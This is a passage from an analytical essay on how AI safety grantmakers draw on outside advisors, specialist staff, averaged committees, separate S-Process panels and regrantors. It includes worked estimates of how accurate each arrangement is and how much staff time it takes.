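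Green-Lowe also objected that grantmakers don't have to follow outside experts' advice. A funder gains credibility by saying it consulted experts, and outsiders can't tell whether it followed their advice. A grantmaker who sides with a consultant against her manager may damage her career and some of her friendships, while ignoring the consultant carries no such risk. She also won't learn from results that she was wrong, since AI governance provides so little feedback. Green-Lowe knew of no procedure requiring grantmakers to record when and why they rejected expert advice. He therefore wanted political experts on the staff, where colleagues would find them harder to ignore.

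Open Philanthropy's handling of MIRI partly supports him. In 2017, its staff went against the balance of their advisors' opinions, as they were free to do. But they published their reasons, so outsiders could dispute them.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, policy advisors had no vote but seem to have come close to having a veto. One negative opinion was usually enough to get a proposal rejected, and it could outweigh the support of enthusiasts. With MIRI, one enthusiast had mattered more than several doubters. Both practices might be reasonable, because a weak theorem mostly wastes money, while a clumsy campaign could set back everyone else trying to influence the same officials. But if a single objection can end an application, it is important that the person objecting understands politics.

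### Misjudging the advisor

Both of Green-Lowe's objections come down to how accurate an advisor is and how accurate the grantmaker thinks the advisor is. The worked example can show what happens when these differ. As before, the grantmaker's own error in the unfamiliar field is 2, and she funds proposals whose expected quality exceeds 1. She now combines her impression with an advisor's, whose mistakes are unrelated to hers:

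expected quality = (her impression ÷ 4 + advisor's impression ÷ e²) ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 1/e²)

Here e is the error the grantmaker believes the advisor makes, and her belief may be wrong. An expert's true error is 1, and a newcomer's is 2, the same as the grantmaker's own.

| Advisor | How she treats the advice | Unfamiliar proposals funded | Average true quality of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.3% | 1.16 |
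| Expert | As an expert's | 9.0% | 1.35 |
| Expert | As no better than her own view | 2.3% | 1.58 |
| Newcomer | As no better than her own view | 4.2% | 1.23 |
| Newcomer | As an expert's | 17.5% | 0.76 |

If a grantmaker trusts a real expert no more than she trusts herself, most of the benefit of the expert's advice disappears. The few projects she funds are excellent, so she couldn't tell from her record that she had turned down many good ones. Green-Lowe had a similar fear about advice that staff can ignore.

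A grantmaker who mistakes a newcomer for an expert funds far more projects, and on average they fall below her bar. Overrating newcomers would therefore lead funders to waste money on advocacy rather than underfund it, so inexperienced advisors alone can't explain why funders rejected groups like the Center for AI Policy. They could explain the rejections if they disliked advocacy, or if funders treated their objections as vetoes.

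Even an advisor who is only somewhat reliable helps if the grantmaker knows how reliable he is, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. People in the same circle of friends often do. The hard part is knowing how far to trust someone in a field she doesn't understand. Open Philanthropy had this difficulty and relied on reputation and on what its existing advisors thought of a new reviewer.

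### Replies from funders and later reviews

Green-Lowe reports that none of the funders who responded to his draft explained how they could judge political proposals without political experts on staff, or how they weighed the advice they took. One grant manager replied that such public complaints could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer either objection. The funders may have had better answers they preferred not to give publicly.

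When the Long-Term Future Fund was struggling to recruit technical grantmakers, someone from the Center for AI Policy suggested that it hire full-time staff from ordinary foundations to examine budgets, organisation charts and performance targets, and pay part-time advisors to judge the science. This would free researchers from most of the paperwork. But the staff making the decisions would have to take the technical advice largely on trust, which is the situation Green-Lowe wanted to end for politics.

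Open Philanthropy continued to use reviewers for some of its own research. In 2021 it asked them to read a draft report by Joe Carlsmith and answer a set of questions. According to one reviewer's copy of the form, Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith would see the answers by default so that he could improve the next version. Advice is easier to use here than in the MIRI review, because an author can choose which suggestions to adopt without anybody losing a grant.

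At its present pace, Coefficient Giving would find it hard to give grants a review like the one of MIRI. Dewey alone spent 100 hours on that review, or two and a half working weeks, which is longer than Coefficient took to approve the grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. That doesn't include the time spent by the advisors, the academics and MIRI's staff.

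## Giving specialists a say in the decision

A grantmaker can ignore a consultant more easily than someone who shares the decision. Funders have shared decisions by hiring specialists, averaging the votes of a committee, appointing temporary evaluators and giving budgets to people outside the organisation. Each method could bring money to fields the funder had been missing, or improve its choices within them, though it takes some staff time. Almost nobody has measured whether the grants got better, although it is fairly easy to find out who received the power to make them.

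### Specialists on the staff

When Open Philanthropy began hiring, it admitted that it knew very little about what makes a good program officer. The first quality it looked for was agreement between a program officer and her manager on what they wanted to achieve in a cause and why. She also had to justify her choices convincingly to her managers, deal well with people, and recognise when a question was outside her expertise. Deep knowledge of a field wasn't on this general list, although job advertisements for particular causes added their own requirements.

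Agreement on strategy mattered because program officers would have a lot of freedom. But requiring it could also screen out the specialists a funder most needs. A lobbyist who thinks the funder pays for too much research might fail the test on strategy. A law professor might pass it and still be unable to convince a manager who has never read a law review article. If the manager trusts the professor's view of legal work no more than her own, hiring him adds little.

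Green-Lowe welcomed the governance expert Open Philanthropy hired in April 2025, but he didn't think one or two people could judge a whole field of advocacy proposals. He wanted Open Philanthropy to advertise for at least two more advocacy experts, and the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic for at least one each. The expert was probably Melanie Harris. According to her Coefficient Giving profile, she joined that month after more than seven years in the US government, including at the White House budget office and on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. She had also worked in government relations for Amazon's cloud business, so she would probably meet Green-Lowe's standard for an advocacy expert.

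More people with political experience joined Coefficient Giving in 2026. According to their Coefficient Giving profiles, Zachary Atran had advised Congressman Ted Lieu and handled federal and state policy at TechNet, a technology industry group, and Pavan Chima had been a British diplomat for more than ten years before working on AI policy at Amazon. Like Harris, both are senior policy advisors, and neither profile mentions making grants. They may have more influence than an outside consultant because they are colleagues, but their titles don't show that they can approve anything.

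Samantha Wright, who joined Coefficient Giving in June 2026, leads its grantmaking for strategic communications, according to its profile of her. She previously funded climate communications at the Waverley Street Foundation and spent over a decade building campaigns in film and social-impact media. A year earlier, Green-Lowe had found nobody at the five funders who had been a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation.

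A larger transfer of power came in July, when Coefficient Giving announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that Watney would take over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him for that purpose. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient supported early on. His appointment adds policy experience and also fits the critics' claim that funders hire people whose work they know from having funded it.

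Watney might be a borderline case by Green-Lowe's definitions, since he spent most of his career at think tanks. In Coefficient Giving's announcement, Watney argued that philanthropy should help prepare good policy ideas in advance and bring in capable people to debate them. Green-Lowe thought there were already plenty of ideas. But Watney's team is also supposed to build lasting coalitions across party lines, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. Another 2026 advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, listed a campaign strategist with experience of running or funding advocacy among the people Coefficient Giving wanted.

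Any change in the mix of grants after the portfolio passes to Watney would be hard to attribute to the new grantmaker, even though the date of the handover is known. The budget is growing quickly, Watney is hiring a whole team, and Muehlhauser's team may still make some US policy grants. The mix could change because of the money or the decision to expand.

The effect of Harris's arrival is no easier to study. The governance team directed more than $140 million in 2025, partly before she joined, and no public record links a particular grant to her. Open Philanthropy had also recommended funding for a lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, before she arrived. Longview has published no evaluation of how its 2025 search for a US policy specialist affected its grants. Neither funder has a documented case of an advocacy grant that its earlier team could not have judged.

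### Security and China

A funder can support a field before hiring a specialist in it, as happened with information security. In 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for someone to lead grants in this area, which includes protecting AI model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft. By then it had supported the field-building organisation Heron, several cybersecurity benchmarks, and a RAND centre that wrote a report on securing model weights.

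Some of that work involved people with related skills. In the comments under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient grantmaker praised a colleague, Abbey, for working with Heron on a shortlist of pressing security problems. She is apparently Abbey Chaver, whose job is to grow the field in general. Coefficient Giving's *Abbey Chaver* profile says she studied computer science and worked on products that catch fraud and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text an AI system reads. A specialist might still find security projects that she and her colleagues would miss, but the funder had entered security without one.

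A generalist would find it harder to learn the skills needed for the China specialist role. Coefficient Giving asked for fluent Mandarin and a strong background in China studies for the role, which supports Chinese contributions to AI safety and cooperation with the West. A grantmaker who doesn't know Mandarin depends on translators even to find out who is doing the work. No published evaluation compares grants in China or information security before and after a specialist took charge of them.

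### What a specialist's record would show

Even with good records, a funder could easily miss the benefit of hiring a specialist. Suppose that a generalist and a specialist each judge the same 1,000 proposals from the unfamiliar field in the worked example, with errors of 2 and 1:

| Evaluator | Proposals funded | Funded projects truly above the bar | Good projects missed, out of 159 |
|---|---|---|---|
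| Generalist | 13 | 7 (57%) | 152 |
| Specialist | 79 | 52 (66%) | 107 |

The specialist finds about seven times as many good projects as the generalist, but the share of her grants that turn out well is only nine percentage points higher. To detect that difference reliably, a funder would need to see the results of more than 400 grants from each of them. Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants in 2025. Most of the benefit comes from projects that the generalist would have turned down, which don't appear in the generalist's record.

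A funder could learn more by keeping rejected proposals and asking a new specialist to read a sample without knowing what happened to them. If the specialist wanted to fund many of them, the earlier team had either missed good projects or set a higher bar. The funder could then follow up on the projects that found money elsewhere to help determine which explanation is right.

### Whom to hire

In his reply to Scott Alexander under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that specialist roles, such as those in security and China, more or less require several years of experience, while many generalist roles don't. But he could hire only so many early-career generalists before he needed more experienced people to manage them.

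Coefficient Giving reported that many of its most effective biosecurity grantmakers had no background in biology, which gives some support to the view that able people can learn a field on the job. It made this judgement about its own staff in a job advertisement, and didn't publish a comparison with the biologists. Biosecurity grants also cover protective equipment and new organisations, where knowing how to run a project may matter more than virology. In the same advertisement, the organisation called expertise a significant asset where AI and biology meet.

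Hiring a specialist doesn't always add expertise from a new field. For a role on AI companies' safety frameworks, Coefficient Giving expected at least three years of relevant experience, typically in AI safety and governance, and at least five for the senior role. Someone with that background would probably make better decisions about frameworks, but she would come from a field the funder already supports. The three legal scholars would benefit only if she also knew tort law.

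The former Long-Term Future Fund manager who wanted colleagues with more time and less expertise was worried instead that fund managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or guidance. The manager thought quite a few people outside the usual circle could do the job well with more hours and support, but admitted never having done the hiring.

The worked example partly supports this argument, because a generalist given four times as long can match the specialist. Whether using the generalist is cheaper than hiring the specialist depends on how many proposals arrive. If the specialist needs 20 hours for each investigation and the generalist needs 80, the specialist saves 600 hours a year on ten legal proposals but only 120 on two, and recruiting and managing her could use up much of those 120 hours. A full-time lawyer therefore makes more sense for a large funder that is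 looking for legal projects than for a small one that gets an occasional application. The calculation also assumes that an outsider can learn what she needs from the proposal and a few calls, which seems unlikely when the work requires Mandarin or knowledge of the unwritten rules of Congress.

Several people proposed recruiting for skill at grantmaking instead. One suggestion was to hire full-time staff from ordinary foundations and have part-time advisors judge the science. This was partly a response to the Long-Term Future Fund's trouble with part-time managers. One of the fund's managers had said that very few competent people wanted to make grants full-time. Assessing a part-timer's judgement took a lot of effort for perhaps a quarter of a full-time employee's work, and the fund had to assess replacements sooner because part-timers tended to leave.

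The person who made the suggestion asked whether 40 hours spent on recruiting produced 100 hours of useful grantmaking or only 20, but nobody gave a figure. The fund's managers typically worked 3 to 10 hours a week, so a recruit would take 4 to 13 weeks to work as many hours as the search had taken. Part-time hiring can therefore be worth the time, but not if people leave after one busy season. A full-time foundation officer would work more hours for each hour spent recruiting, but the fund would still have to find advisors and decide how far to trust them.

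In a separate discussion, someone argued that experienced grantmakers from neighbouring fields mainly lack context, which they could pick up faster than a newcomer could learn grantmaking. Another person agreed but said that active grantmaking depends more on knowledge of the field. That seems right, because a careful foundation officer can check a budget or spot a badly run charity in any field, but she can't tell which organisation is missing from a field she has just entered. Wright's appointment could test this, since she has grantmaking experience and her subject, communications, carries over from climate change to AI.

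### Averaging a committee's votes

Open Philanthropy shared the decision on MIRI's 2019 grant among several people. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who set the size of grants to some of the largest organisations in the effective altruism community. Members read and discussed the organisations' submissions. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later, and each grant was the average of the members' allocations.

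Outsiders therefore had votes, unlike the academics who had reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reports a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including a later top-up. The three-year grant from 2017 was still running, so for a time MIRI received about $2.6 million a year, roughly five times the yearly rate of its first grant. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as it had before, and the committee's main contribution was to set the size of the grant.

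Open Philanthropy said it ran the experiment because its staff found it hard to settle on the right amounts and didn't understand each organisation well enough to hold it to account, given how much of its funding they provided. They hoped that involving more people would make the decisions less idiosyncratic. They averaged allocations instead of requiring a majority or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement.

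How much room that leaves depends on the project. Suppose that one of five evaluators wants to give the liability study its full $400,000 and the other four want to give it nothing:

| How the funder decides | What the study gets |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing |
| Average of the five allocations | $80,000 |
| S-Process | Up to $400,000, if the funder trusts the supporter enough |
| The supporter is a regrantor | Up to $400,000, if her budget is large enough |

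Averaging votes on grant size protects a lone specialist's influence better than majority rule does, but it works badly for small projects that need their full budget to go ahead. MIRI could have used almost any amount, so an averaged grant suited it. Three scholars given a fifth of their budget might have to drop their project.

A committee can also pool what its members know, but only if they know different things. In the worked example, four generalists whose mistakes are unrelated are together as accurate as one specialist, and would fund 7.9 percent of the unfamiliar proposals. If the generalists share mistakes because none of them has studied law, adding more of them is a poor substitute for adding a lawyer. With half of each generalist's squared error shared in this way, five of them would fund 3.3 percent of the proposals, and even a committee of hundreds would fund no more than 4.2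 percent.

Open Philanthropy called its committee "a small set of close-in people", chosen because they knew the organisations. The committee set grant amounts for existing grantees, so it wasn't a way to reach new fields. Open Philanthropy closed it in February 2022 and gave the work to two grantmaking teams. It has not published an evaluation of whether the averaged grants were better than a single program officer's would have been, or of how much time the committee took.

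### Separate panels with their own money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone further than other AI safety funders in giving different groups of evaluators power over the same pool of applications. Since 2024 it has run two small panels alongside its main one. According to the fund's *S-Process Tracks*, one panel is made up of people who particularly value freedom and the other of people who particularly value fairness. The fund thought that both values benefit everyone, but that each had become associated with one side of politics and could get lost in a search for consensus.

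The panels therefore differ in values, not in academic training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of its twelve recommenders in 2025 without listing their disciplines. All three panels could assess any eligible application, and the results by panel were very uneven:

| Panel | Recommenders | Expected total | Actual total | Grants this panel alone supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $15.0 million | 10 |
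| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $14.0 million | 17 |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | 3 |

Thirty of the 88 grants each got all their money from a single panel, so the choice of judges clearly mattered. The fairness panel alone supported three of them: $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University and $141,000 for a collaboration between two Berkeley organisations. Together these three made up about 1.5 percent of the round.

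This is the best available evidence that different evaluators can lead a fund to support different grantees, but it has limits. A panel that gave a project nothing didn't necessarily reject it. Recommenders in the S-Process usually see less value in giving a project another dollar as others contribute, so they may give nothing because someone else has already funded it. All three of the fairness panel's projects had also won faster Speculation Grants, totaling $160,000, from other part-time evaluators, so the fund would have given them some money even without the panel.

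Special panels didn't reserve money for their own subjects either. The freedom panel's largest recommendations went to two established AI safety organisations, with $1.56 million for MIRI and $1 million for PIBBSS, a research programme. Applications that flagged only freedom received $1.1 million from all sources. The two grantees with "legal" in their names, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Stichting Legal Safety Lab, got all their money from the main panel.

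A seat on a panel also did not guarantee that a specialist would direct much money. Recommenders on the freedom panel directed almost eight times as much as those on the fairness panel, although both panels had three members and the same expected budget. Jaan Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, so he determines how much power a specialist has.

The same round also tested averaging, with the fund allocating $3.6 million through a simulated recommender whose preferences were the average of everyone's. This money went to 28 of the 55 grants that had support from at least two panels, but to only 3 of the 33 that had support from just one. FAR AI, a broadly popular research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. The Cornell laboratory got none of this money, as one would expect if averaging favours projects that many people like a little over projects that a few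 people like a lot.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund regularly brings in new recommenders. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) named six, and the three who reappeared on the 2025 list had all served on the special panels. Turnover brings in new contacts and opinions, but it leaves less time to find out whose judgement is good. The fund has not published an evaluation of whether one panel's chosen projects did better than another's.

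The system seems to take little of evaluators' time for the money it allocates. Even if all twelve recommenders had worked full-time for the month or two that Scott Alexander mentioned, together they would have spent one to two years allocating $34 million, or $17–34 million per year of work. Coefficient Giving reported an average of more than $10 million a year for each of its grantmakers. But recommenders choose among applications, while Coefficient's staff also recruit founders and help design projects. The estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also leaves out its administrators and the people who approve Speculation Grants.

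In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with an expected $2–4 million. It chose separate recommenders with experience in each subject, and hoped to support work that earlier rounds had overlooked. These panels come much closer to remedying missing expertise than the freedom and fairness panels do. They also have their own money, so animal welfare projects don't have to compete with alignment projects. None of the three covers law or politics, so the liability study would still have to compete in the main round.

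### Temporary managers and people with their own budgets

The Long-Term Future Fund tried guest managers, who evaluated applications for a limited period. They could bring knowledge that the permanent managers lacked, but somebody had to check their work. The chair found that the time needed to oversee each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. An evaluator with two months' experience would therefore need about six times as much of the chair's time per application as one with a year's. Because so many managers left, the fund kept having to supervise newcomers closely. It has not published an evaluation of the guests' decisions or a breakdown of their fields.

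Open Philanthropy also let some outsiders, whom it called external investigators, propose grants, but barred them from recommending organisations they were affiliated with. One of them, the philosopher Will MacAskill, recommended renewing support for an advocacy group that promotes approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The group had already won a ballot initiative in Fargo, North Dakota. External investigators can bring a funder projects that its staff wouldn't have looked for. However, the staff discussed MacAskill's reasoning and made the decision, so they could still have rejected the grant because of gaps in their own knowledge.

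A regrantor doesn't need the funder's permission for each grant. A funder that gave a torts professor a $500,000 budget would gain her contacts and judgement, and she could fund the liability study without first explaining tort law to an engineer. Regranting seems to take little central staff time, since Manifund needs only one full-time employee, although that figure excludes the regrantors' own hours. The funder still has to choose the professor, and may choose a friend of a friend. The professor may also favour her own school of legal thought, with no colleague able to notice.

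A commenter under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggested that Coefficient let more people start by making very small grants, watch how they do, and give the best larger budgets and eventually jobs. This would limit the damage from a bad choice of regrantor. But identifying the good regrantors would take a long time, because small grants fail for many reasons and each person would make only a few. No published study compares regrantors' choices with those of salaried staff in the same field.

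Government funders can include several disciplines in a programme from the start. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in 2025, invites proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning, and draws its expert advisers from more than one of them. This helps with the problem of outsiders who never apply, because a complexity theorist who has never met an AI safety grantmaker can see from the call that her field is welcome. No evaluation yet shows whether a mixed group of experts picks better alignment projects than machine-learning researchers would alone. A mixed panel could divide the work as in the NASA experiment, but in difficult cases its members may defer to whoever is closest to the subject, so that one person's judgement again decides the grant.
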